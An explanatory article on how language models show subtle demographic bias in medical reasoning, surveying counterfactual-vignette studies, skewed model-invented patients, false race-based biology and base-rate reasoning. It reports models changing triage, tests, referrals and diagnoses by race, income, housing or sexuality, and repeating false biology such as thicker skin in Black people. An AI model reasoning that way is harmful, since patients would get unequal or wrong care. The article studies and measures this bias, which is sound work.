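# Subtle demographic stereotypes in the medical reasoning of language models, and why filters miss them

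## What is a subtle demographic stereotype in a medical answer?

A demographic stereotype in medicine links a group of people to a diagnosis, a risk or a kind of behaviour more strongly than the medical evidence justifies. The group may share a race, a sex, a social class or a way of speaking. Doctors have relied on such associations for centuries, and textbooks, case reports and patient records preserve many of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from such text. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), developers are now building these models into tools for writing notes, sorting patients by urgency and supporting decisions. A model used in this way can repeat a stereotype without writing anything offensive.

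In an invented case, a 44-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with two hours of pressing chest pain. He has a prescription for a daily blood pressure tablet, his blood pressure is 158/94, and his first heart tracing is normal. A doctor pastes the note into a language model and asks what to do next. When the note describes the patient as white, the model recommends aspirin, a repeat tracing and a blood test for heart muscle damage. When the note describes him as Black but is otherwise identical, the model recommends the same three steps and adds a urine drug screen and a remark that the team should "address medication adherence", meaning find out whether he really takes his tablets.

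Either answer would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it alone. Cocaine can cause chest pain, so a drug screen is defensible, and missed tablets could explain the raised blood pressure. But the note doesn't mention drugs or missed doses, and if the findings justify a drug screen, they justify it for both men. The fault is in the difference between the two answers, and a doctor treating one patient sees only one of them. A single pair of answers would not prove much either, because current models still give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

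A *vignette* is a short written description of a patient, used as a test case. Two versions of a vignette that differ only in a demographic detail form a *counterfactual pair*. The detail can be an explicit label, such as "Black" or "female", or a *proxy cue* that suggests the trait without stating it, such as a first name, a dialect or a preferred language. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) describe a test with two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among Americans of African descent. They warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because ethnicity has many aspects and few are as easy to swap as a name.

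*Overt bias* appears in the text itself, as a slur or a demeaning generalisation. *Subtle bias* becomes visible only when someone compares answers about different patients or notices unstated assumptions. A reviewer could have rejected the answer on sight if the model had written that men like this patient usually take drugs, but the model only included a drug screen, without any openly biased statement.

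### The forms it takes

Subtle bias in medical answers takes three forms, and they need different kinds of comparison to bring them out.

One subtle stereotype is a skewed picture of who has a disease. Suppose a lecturer asks a model for a teaching case about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs and is more common in Black than in white Americans. The model has to give the patient an age, a sex and a race, and almost any choice is plausible. But if twenty requests produce twenty Black women, the model has presented a disease that is more common in one group as if it occurred only in that group. Students who learn from these cases may then be slow to consider sarcoidosis in a white man. The skew isn't visible in any single case. Detecting it requires comparing many cases with the base rate, which is how common the condition is in a given group.

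Different decisions for the same findings are easier to count. Besides the drug screen, examples would be a weaker painkiller, a longer wait, or a referral to a psychiatrist where another patient gets a scan. Counterfactual pairs suit this form well because they change the patient's demographic trait and keep the clinical facts fixed. Some changes of decision are justified, since a woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man would not. Whoever builds the pairs therefore has to choose cases in which the trait should make no difference.

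A stereotype can also appear as loaded wording or an unsupported assumption in the explanation that comes with the answer. The remark about adherence is an example, and it could have appeared even if the model had ordered identical tests for both men. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that when a prompt includes the patient's demographics, a model may add assumptions about adherence, lifestyle, pain perception or socioeconomic status without changing its final answer. They argue that such language can affect how a clinician interprets the case, how the record describes the patient and which follow-up questions come first. A test that scores only the final answer misses this form, which is also the hardest to score because somebody has to judge whether a remark goes beyond the evidence in the note.

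### Unequal care among human clinicians

Unequal treatment of pain is well documented, and it is probably the most useful example of unequal care for understanding what a model might learn from medical text. Pain has no objective marker, so a clinician has to interpret what the patient says and does, and assumptions can easily influence that interpretation.

*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) reviews an emergency-room study in which 57% of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, against 74% of white patients, despite similar reported pain. It also reviews a study of advanced cancer in which 35% of patients from racial minorities received the prescriptions that World Health Organization guidelines recommend, against 50% of other patients. The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and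 Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which women were less likely than men with similar pain scores to get any pain relief (60% against 67%) or an opioid (45% against 56%), but the results of other studies of sex and pain are mixed.

Care can be unequal even when a group does not receive fewer opioids. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany*, an article on pain and racism, describes American research from 2024 in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive opioids alone, rather than a mix of drugs that controls pain better and lowers the risk of dependency. Checking only whether Black patients received fewer opioids would have missed this difference.

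Clinicians might recognise the pain and fail to treat it, or they might not recognise it in the first place. There is evidence for the second explanation. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, compared with the patients' own ratings. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that Black and white Americans, including registered nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain, and traced the assumption to perceptions of status and hardship more than to race as such. If that is right, cues to a patient's class could trigger the same assumption.

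In the 2016 study, Hoffman and colleagues examined a more specific possible cause, false beliefs about the body. They recruited 418 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) and analysed the answers of 222 who were white, born in the United States and native speakers of English. Each read two mock cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. A name such as Darnell or Connor and an explicit label in the notes indicated race. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote what they would prescribe. The researchers scored a narcotic as the accurate choice because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had recommended one for each case. Participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people. Eleven were false, for instance that Black people have thicker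 skin or that their blood clots faster.

About half the trainees called at least one false statement possibly, probably or definitely true. That threshold is low, and the average trainee accepted only about 12% of the false statements. Still, 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents accepted the statement that Black people have thicker skin than white people. Trainees who accepted more false statements than most rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and their prescriptions were 15 percentage points less accurate for the Black patient. Trainees who accepted few false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and the accuracy of their prescriptions did not differ detectably by the patient's race.

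The two groups were biased in opposite directions, so the patient's race had no significant effect by itself across the whole sample, and a single average would have hidden the bias. The bias also did not depend on hostility. In the earlier research that the paper reviews, racial attitudes did not predict who would underrate or undertreat Black patients' pain, with one exception. The study is limited because it used mock cases instead of real care, measured beliefs without changing them, and found small effects. The result for prescriptions also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the alternative analyses. The study is good evidence that false beliefs and unequal judgments go together, but weaker evidence that the beliefs cause the judgments.

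A computer program can also produce unequal care without anyone holding a false belief about anyone's body. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program, not a language model, that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the health system referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

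Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and asked whether the same score meant the same state of health. In symbols, with *R* for the score and *Y* for a measure of health such as the number of chronic conditions, an unbiased score satisfies

E[*Y* | *R*, white] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

which means that patients with equal scores are on average equally ill, whatever their race. They were not. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fair score by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

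The problem arose because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but had the program predict future health care costs as a stand-in. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the program scored them as less needy. This spending gap appears only when comparing patients who are equally ill. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more per year than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. The program's output was a number, so there was no wording for anyone to object to.

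### How developers train and filter a language model

A language model learns to predict text, and medical text records what clinicians noticed, believed and did, which may differ from what their patients needed.

The first stage of training is *pretraining*, in which developers collect an enormous body of text and train the model to predict what comes next in it. After each error, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to make the right continuation more likely. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of that model's training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining optimizes only for accurate prediction. If case reports mention drug use more often when the patient is Black, a model that assigns drug use a higher probability after the word "Black" will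 predict those reports better, whether or not the doctors who wrote them had good reason to mention it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards and penalises answers based on people's preferences. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The part of this further training that teaches a model which answers to give and which to avoid is called *safety training*, or alignment.

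Filtering happens at three stages. Before pretraining, a *data filter* removes documents from the training text. It may be a list of words or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI says it uses keyword rules and classifiers, among other methods, to screen out illegal material, and more generally that it filtered the text "for quality and safety". Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents.

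Safety training is a filter in a looser sense, because it makes some answers less likely and others more likely without deleting any of the text the model has already learned from.

Once the model is in use, a *content classifier*, or guardrail, can check prompts and answers. This separate model labels each text safe or unsafe so that the product can block the unsafe ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. It also recommends layering safeguards, since one may catch what another misses. Extra layers may add less protection against subtle bias than one would expect, because such a filter ordinarily judges one document or one conversation at a time. A classifier checking the second chest-pain answer would have only a sensible list of tests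 and a polite remark about tablets to judge, without the model's advice for the white patient to compare them with.

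## When is using a patient's race or sex a stereotype rather than sound medicine?

A reviewer comparing the two answers can't call every difference between them a stereotype, because some diseases are more common in one group than in another, and a doctor who ignored this would diagnose less well. Whether a model has used race or sex soundly depends on how much the disease's frequency differs between groups and how far the patient's symptoms and test results already settle the diagnosis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, quantifies both.

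### Bayes' rule and the weight of a base rate

The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of disease before the doctor knows anything about the individual, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the findings occur in people with the disease as in people without it. The posterior odds are the odds the doctor should give the disease after considering the findings.

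Suppose that, among patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint, 1% of the men and 2% of the women have a particular disease. A man and a woman arrive with identical findings, which have a likelihood ratio of 20. The man's prior odds are 1 to 99, so his posterior odds are 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. The woman's prior odds are 2 to 98, so her posterior odds are 40 to 98, a probability of 29%. A doctor who thinks the disease is more likely in the woman is reasoning correctly.

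Now suppose a model works as if the base rate in women were 10%. Her odds then rise from 10:90 to 200:90, a probability of 69%. The model has the direction of the sex difference right but its size badly wrong, so a patient who probably doesn't have the disease appears likely to have it.

| Base rate | Findings with a ratio of 20 | Findings with a ratio of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (men) | 17% | 95% |
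| 2% (women, true) | 29% | 98% |
| 10% (women, exaggerated) | 69% | 99.6% |

Very strong evidence, such as a highly specific test, nearly eliminates the true difference between a man's and a woman's probability of disease, along with most of the harm from exaggerating it. Race and sex should therefore count most early on, when a doctor knows little else, which is also when a wrong base rate does the most harm. If a model still gives a man and a woman different diagnoses after a decisive test, base rates can't explain the difference.

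A real difference in probability also doesn't always justify a different decision. If doctors order a scan whenever the probability exceeds 10%, the man at 17% and the woman at 29% should both get one. Only a threshold between 17% and 29% would justify scanning her and not him.

### Estimating a model's base rates from invented patients

Researchers can't look up the base rates a model works with, but they can ask it to invent patients with a disease and count who appears. Bayes' rule then turns the count into an implied relative risk, meaning how many times likelier the disease would have to be in one group than in the other to produce such a set of patients:

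relative risk = (women ÷ men among the patients) ÷ (women ÷ men in the population)

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, tallied the demographics of the patients that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, described for 18 conditions. They wrote ten prompts asking for a short patient presentation and ran each one 100 times per condition. For rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease of the joints, GPT-4 specified the patient's gender in 935 cases and made 911 of them women, or 97%. The real share of women among patients is about 66%, according to Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, who take the figure from a study published in 1980. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, a share of 66% means that women have about twice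 the risk of men, and a share of 97% means that they have 32 times the risk. The unrounded count, 911 women to 24 men, gives 38 times, because the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the share when it is close to 100%.

The population term matters more for race. GPT-4 made 966 of 1,000 sarcoidosis patients Black, odds of about 28 to 1. Black Americans are about 14% of the US population, odds of about 0.16 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second implies that their risk is roughly 175 times that of everyone else. The exaggerated 10% in the worked example is mild by comparison.

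The patients GPT-4 generated differed significantly from US prevalence data for 16 of the 18 conditions. The exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which each affect only one sex. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally, GPT-4 mostly described men. It generally under-represented Hispanic and Asian patients, but over-represented them for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

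In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-4 exercise with two newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to see whether the skew persisted. Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. The 36,000 vignettes covered the same 18 conditions, but this time the prompts specified a US population. The researchers counted a condition as misrepresented if any group's share was more than 20 percentage points from the published figure. o3-mini misrepresented race in 14 conditions, DeepSeek-R1 in 16 and GPT-4 in 12. They misrepresented gender in 10, 12 and 12 conditions, respectively. The median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the older publication, not a new run, so the apparent worsening is less certain than the lack of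 improvement. Both newer models date from early 2025 and now have successors.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to help either. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, used seven open models to generate 140,000 synthetic health records for 20 diseases. The larger models wrote more complete records, but the patients in them were more demographically skewed.

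In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan to generate cases of patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or hepatitis B, then compared the 8,289 usable cases with Chinese national surveys. Qwen overstated the share of ethnic minorities among patients with high blood pressure, while Ernie and Baichuan understated it. The real share is about 10%, but it was 20% in Qwen's cases, 1.5% in Ernie's and zero in Baichuan's.

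The table converts some of these results into odds, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population.

| Model and condition | Generated share | Real share | Implied odds | Real odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rheumatoid arthritis | 97% women | 66% | 38 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| GPT-4, multiple sclerosis | 96% women | 76% | 22 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Qwen-14B, multiple sclerosis | 97% women | 76% | 36 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
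| Llama 2 13B, high blood pressure (US) | 96% men | 52% | 22 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Ernie, high blood pressure (China) | 79% men | 42% | 3.8 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

Not every study finds the racial skew. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024) had three chatbots generate cancer cases and did not find Black or Hispanic patients over-represented for any cancer it covered. Zack and colleagues had also found little excess of Black patients for colon cancer, so the skew may depend on the disease.

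### Do skewed cases mean skewed diagnoses?

Inferring a model's base rates from the patients it invents faces a serious objection. If 66% of people with rheumatoid arthritis are women, the most likely patient is always a woman. A model with perfectly accurate figures, asked a thousand separate times for a typical case, could reasonably return a thousand women. The implied relative risk would be infinite, and we could learn nothing from it about how the model diagnoses patients. Docking and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be producing prototypes instead of representative samples.

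Some of the evidence on sex fits this account well. Docking and colleagues tested two models, and both consistently over-represented whichever gender had the larger published share. Where men had a 52% share, Llama 2 raised it to 96%, close to the 100% that would result from always choosing the most common patient.

The format of the question also matters. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026), much of the skew in the models' answers came from forcing them to guess the patient's sex. The researchers gave four models 50 vignettes in which the findings carried no information about sex, and made them choose "male" or "female". Every model labelled all the rheumatology cases female and all the cardiology cases male. When allowed to abstain, ChatGPT did so every time, and the others did so in 58% to 84% of cases at the middle randomness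 setting.

But this explanation fails for race. White Americans are the largest group of patients for most common diseases in the United States because they are the majority of the population, so a model that always picked the most common patient would over-represent them. In Docking and colleagues' data, the models typically under-represented white patients, by a median of 8 points for o3-mini and 21 for DeepSeek-R1.

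The Chinese results are just as hard to explain as models defaulting to the most common patient. Men are a minority of patients with high blood pressure in the national data, but 79% of Ernie's were men. Only 22% of real hepatitis B patients are highly educated, compared with 92% of Qwen's and 85% of Baichuan's. For diabetes, 84% of Ernie's patients had a low level of education, compared with 15% of Qwen's, so the two models can't both match the most common patient.

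At least for race in the American data, the models may be picking the group most associated with the disease instead of the group with the most patients. A disease can be several times more common among Black Americans while most of the people who have it are white. Docking and colleagues examined 20 of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning traces and found that the model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. The sample is small, but this is what one would expect if the model were using a group's relative risk in place of its share of patients.

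The wording of the request does not seem to be the whole problem. To get realistic proportions, Zack and colleagues used prompts that told GPT-4 to consider the prevalence of the disease in each group, but these made little difference. A prompt to avoid bias made the model over-represent women and Black patients in every disease, regardless of the real figures.

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, told four inexpensive models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each demographic group, and named federal data sources. The models filled in a standard depression questionnaire 28,800 times for invented people. Nearly all the individual results were clinically coherent, but 18.2% of the simulated people reached the threshold for treatment, against 7.5% of real adults. Two models shrank the real differences between Black, Hispanic and white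 people, and the other two flattened or reversed them. So a model can misrepresent a population without exaggerating racial differences, as a stereotype usually would.

Zack and colleagues tested separately whether a skewed picture affects a diagnosis, using 19 teaching cases chosen because the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for everyone. In seven of them, changing only the patient's gender or race significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, for whom experts ranked infectious mononucleosis first. GPT-4 did the same for every white patient, but for only 32 of 50 Hispanic men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the rest it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. GPT-4 was also not consistently better at diagnosing a disease in the groups where that disease is more common, as it should have been if it were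 weighing prevalence properly. Liu and colleagues ran the same 19 cases on the Chinese models and found significant changes in 11, again without a consistent direction.

Tsintsiper and colleagues report that lists of five likely diagnoses differed between male and female versions of the same case in 58% to 78% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because chance must account for some of the disagreement. The overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 (where 1 means identical contents) as the researchers raised the randomness setting.

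Other studies found almost no difference in accuracy by race. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, cites work by Ito and colleagues in which GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity. GPT-4 is also the model whose invented patients were so skewed. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on text-only cases, three small ones in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 108 comparisons across the three models, chance alone would produce about five significant differences.

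Bayes' rule may explain how both sets of results could be true. A wrong base rate has little effect on the diagnosis when a case is fully described and the findings are strong, but it can have a large effect when the case is vague. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested the extreme case by asking three models that can read images to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain scan or skin mole without attaching any picture. The only information about the patient was a sentence such as "I am a 32-year-old Black man."

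GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis in 77% of its answers for young Black men, 77% for young Black women and 53% for young white women. For young white men, its most common answer was a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to make a diagnosis from the missing X-ray for everyone except young Black patients, and diagnosed sarcoidosis in 43% of the men and 13% of the women. One answer described the disease as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

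Vohra points out that prejudice and an accurate sense of prevalence would look the same in this test, since sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. This justifies the choice of disease better than the decision to diagnose at all. With no image, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at the base rate, which for sarcoidosis is well under 1% in any racial group. Claude's answers about skin are also hard to explain by prevalence. It diagnosed melanoma in 94% of answers for a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole" and in none when the prompt said "skin lesion", although the base rate shouldn't fall to zero because of that change in wording.

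Skewed vignettes are weak evidence of how a model will diagnose a well-documented patient, but better evidence of what it may assume when the patient's notes have little detail. If a medical school teaches with the vignettes, the skew matters regardless of how the model behaves in the clinic.

### False biology

An exaggerated base rate starts from a real difference, but some claims models have repeated about race describe physical differences that don't exist.

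In Bayes' terms, false beliefs about biology often distort the likelihood ratio, which is the weight the model gives the findings, and leave the base rate alone. If a false belief about her group led a model to give the findings of the woman whose true probability was 29% a ratio of 5 instead of 20, the model's estimate would drop to 9%. More evidence gradually corrects a bad base rate, as the right-hand column of the first table shows, but it can't be relied on to correct a model that gives evidence the wrong weight.

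Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, looked for such claims in ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four physicians wrote nine questions, drawing partly on the false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues had found among medical trainees, and asked each model every question five times. Two physicians then read every answer. All four models gave wrong information about differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. GPT-4 was correct about pain thresholds in every run, while some of Claude's answers asserted a biological difference and supported it with a claim about a pain receptor. All the models correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback in training may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods, though they could not check this. Problems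 often appeared in only some of the five runs, so a single test could have missed them.

On the questions about kidneys, the models failed more subtly, by repeating what had been official medicine. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) traces the adjustment for race to an equation published in 1999, whose developers justified it by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. The adjustment raised a Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), and so delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. For instance, it raised an estimate of 18 to 21, and patients in the United States generally begin to earn waiting time for a kidney at 20 or below.

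The American Society of Nephrology and the National Kidney Foundation now recommend estimating kidney function with an equation that doesn't include race. *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the hospital group Mass General Brigham reclassified one in three of its Black patients when it adopted a race-neutral calculation. Yet in 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still gave the older, race-based approach in some runs and justified it by differences in muscle mass, even when the question did not mention race. In answers about lung capacity, the models mentioned race only when it was in the question.

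*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, a later medical model from Google, which did better on some of them. Its answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race contained no inappropriate racial content, but the researchers still found some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had described.

Test materials can also perpetuate an outdated formula. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, includes a grading prompt that lists "Black vs. non-Black" with sex, age and pregnancy as a common adjustment to check. If the reference answer uses an old equation, a grader following that prompt would penalise a model for leaving race out.

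### Why identical answers for everyone would also be wrong

A model should not always give every group the same answer. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models reviewed in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership altogether would pass those 32.

A model that gave identical advice to patients of every ancestry would be dangerous with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. The drug can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction in people who carry a gene variant called HLA-B*15:02. The variant is fairly common in people of Han Chinese or Thai ancestry and very rare in people of European ancestry, and the drug's US label recommends a genetic test before treatment for patients whose ancestry puts them at risk. The model would either leave out the test for people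 who need it or order it for everyone.

In this example, ancestry is useful only for deciding who needs the test. Once the result shows whether the patient carries the variant, ancestry no longer matters. "Asian" would be a poor substitute for specific ancestry because the variant is rare in Japanese and Korean people. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* (2025) distinguishes more generally between race, a social grouping without clear genetic boundaries, and ancestry, which refers to patterns of inheritance that can affect disease risk and drug response.

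Wang and colleagues propose measuring both kinds of error. Their questions come in two sets, one where the right answer distinguishes between groups and one where it treats them alike. Let *A* be the number of questions in the first set on which the model picks the correct group, *N* the size of that set, and *F* the number of questions in the second set on which it wrongly favours one group. Then

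difference awareness = *A* ÷ *N*

contextual awareness = *A* ÷ (*A* + *F*)

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. If a model picks the correct group throughout the first set but also draws distinctions throughout the second set, it scores a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness when the sets are equal in size. A good medical model needs high scores on both.

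Current models may default to treating groups the same when a question is openly about fairness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on four of these question sets, none of them medical. They compared ordinary prompting and several alternatives with a two-step method, in which the model first decides whether group membership should matter and then answers. The two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. If the same holds in medicine, a model that over-uses race when it invents a patient could still under-use ancestry when someone asks it to be fair.

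Auditors still have to decide which differences are legitimate and list them before testing starts. Zack and colleagues made that kind of decision when they left lower abdominal pain out of their cases.

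## Do stated demographic traits change what models recommend?

Counterfactual pairs test the effect of stated traits more directly than model-invented patients do, because researchers write the case and the model only makes the decision. Some teams have found that adding a word such as "homeless" or "Black" changes recommendations substantially, while others, some testing the same models, have found almost no effect.

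### Emergency cases with and without a label

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the best-known of these tests in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* adds that half the cases were real and half synthetic. The team kept the clinical details of each case the same and changed the labels for race, income, housing, sexuality and gender identity. The models had to decide how urgent the case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

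*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients than for the reference group. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

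The most quoted figure is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but accounts differ on the baseline. The trade publication TechTarget writes "than clinically indicated", while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* writes "than other groups". These two ratios can differ widely. Suppose doctors would refer 5% of patients, and a model refers 20% of unlabelled patients and 33% of gay patients. The model then refers gay patients nearly seven times as often as doctors would, but only 1.65 times as often as unlabelled patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* also describes the differences as departures from what doctors would recommend, which better fits TechTarget's wording. If that wording is right, part of the excess may arise because models over-refer patients in general.

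The study's preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives results for individual models, though it used only 500 cases and 23 labels. The researchers tested GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, and eight open models of the same generation, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B. They compared each labelled patient with a version that had no demographic label. Every model changed its mental health recommendations for some groups, but only two changed their triage, meaning how urgently they thought the patient needed care. GPT-4o's recommendations for mental health assessment rose by 73% for homeless patients and 41% for transgender men. The significant triage shifts were smaller, at about 3%, for homeless patients in Gemma and for Black and Native American patients in Llama. Some changes were decreases, such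 as an 8% drop in mental health recommendations for Arab patients in Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

So the evidence for large effects comes mostly from one of the four questions. A label such as "homeless" is also most likely to be relevant to that question, because mental illness is more common among homeless people. That might justify some extra referrals, but they are harder to defend for bisexual patients with, say, a broken wrist.

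In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5, released in August 2025, using 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o and seemed to do worse on several outcomes. UCSF reports that changing the prompt in the original study reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

### Dizziness and eating disorders

Some of the same researchers later found nearly the opposite. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each with a neutral version and 33 labelled ones, and gave them to twelve models from several families. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, which produced 2.04 million answers.

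The largest differences were again in mental health referrals, but this time the models referred homeless patients less often than neutral ones, by 7.7 percentage points. The drop was 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. The models were 4 points more likely to recommend a brain scan for low-income patients, whereas those in the *Nature Medicine* study recommended less testing for this group.

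A model that simply associated homelessness with mental illness should have made more referrals in both studies. Doctors often consider anxiety as a cause of unexplained dizziness, so the models may already have been referring many of the neutral patients, in which case a label could lower the rate more than it could raise it. This explanation is only a guess, but whatever the cause, a bias measured for one complaint may not predict even the direction of the bias for another.

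Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences shrank when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) designed their study around this contrast. They wrote 1,152 short descriptions of people who were eating too little. Half clearly met the criteria for anorexia nervosa, and the other half were vaguer and included signs of depression, such as social withdrawal. An opening passage stated the patient's gender, race, age, income, command of English, and whether they lived in a city. Ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4, had to reply with only a single diagnosis. The team tested the two Claude models in February 2026 and the other eight in October 2025.

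In the clear cases, the labels made no difference because almost every answer was anorexia. In the ambiguous cases, they made a very large one:

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 62% | 16% |
| Latine | 71% | 7% |

The models diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients. They diagnosed it less often in low-income patients than in high-income ones (20% versus 27%), which fits the old clinical stereotype that anorexia is a disease of affluent white girls. But they also diagnosed it less often in women than in men, which contradicts that stereotype.

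McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than white patients to be diagnosed with depression. That figure is an odds ratio (6.09), which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. Black patients were diagnosed 2.5 times as often as white patients (62% versus 25%), which is still a big difference.

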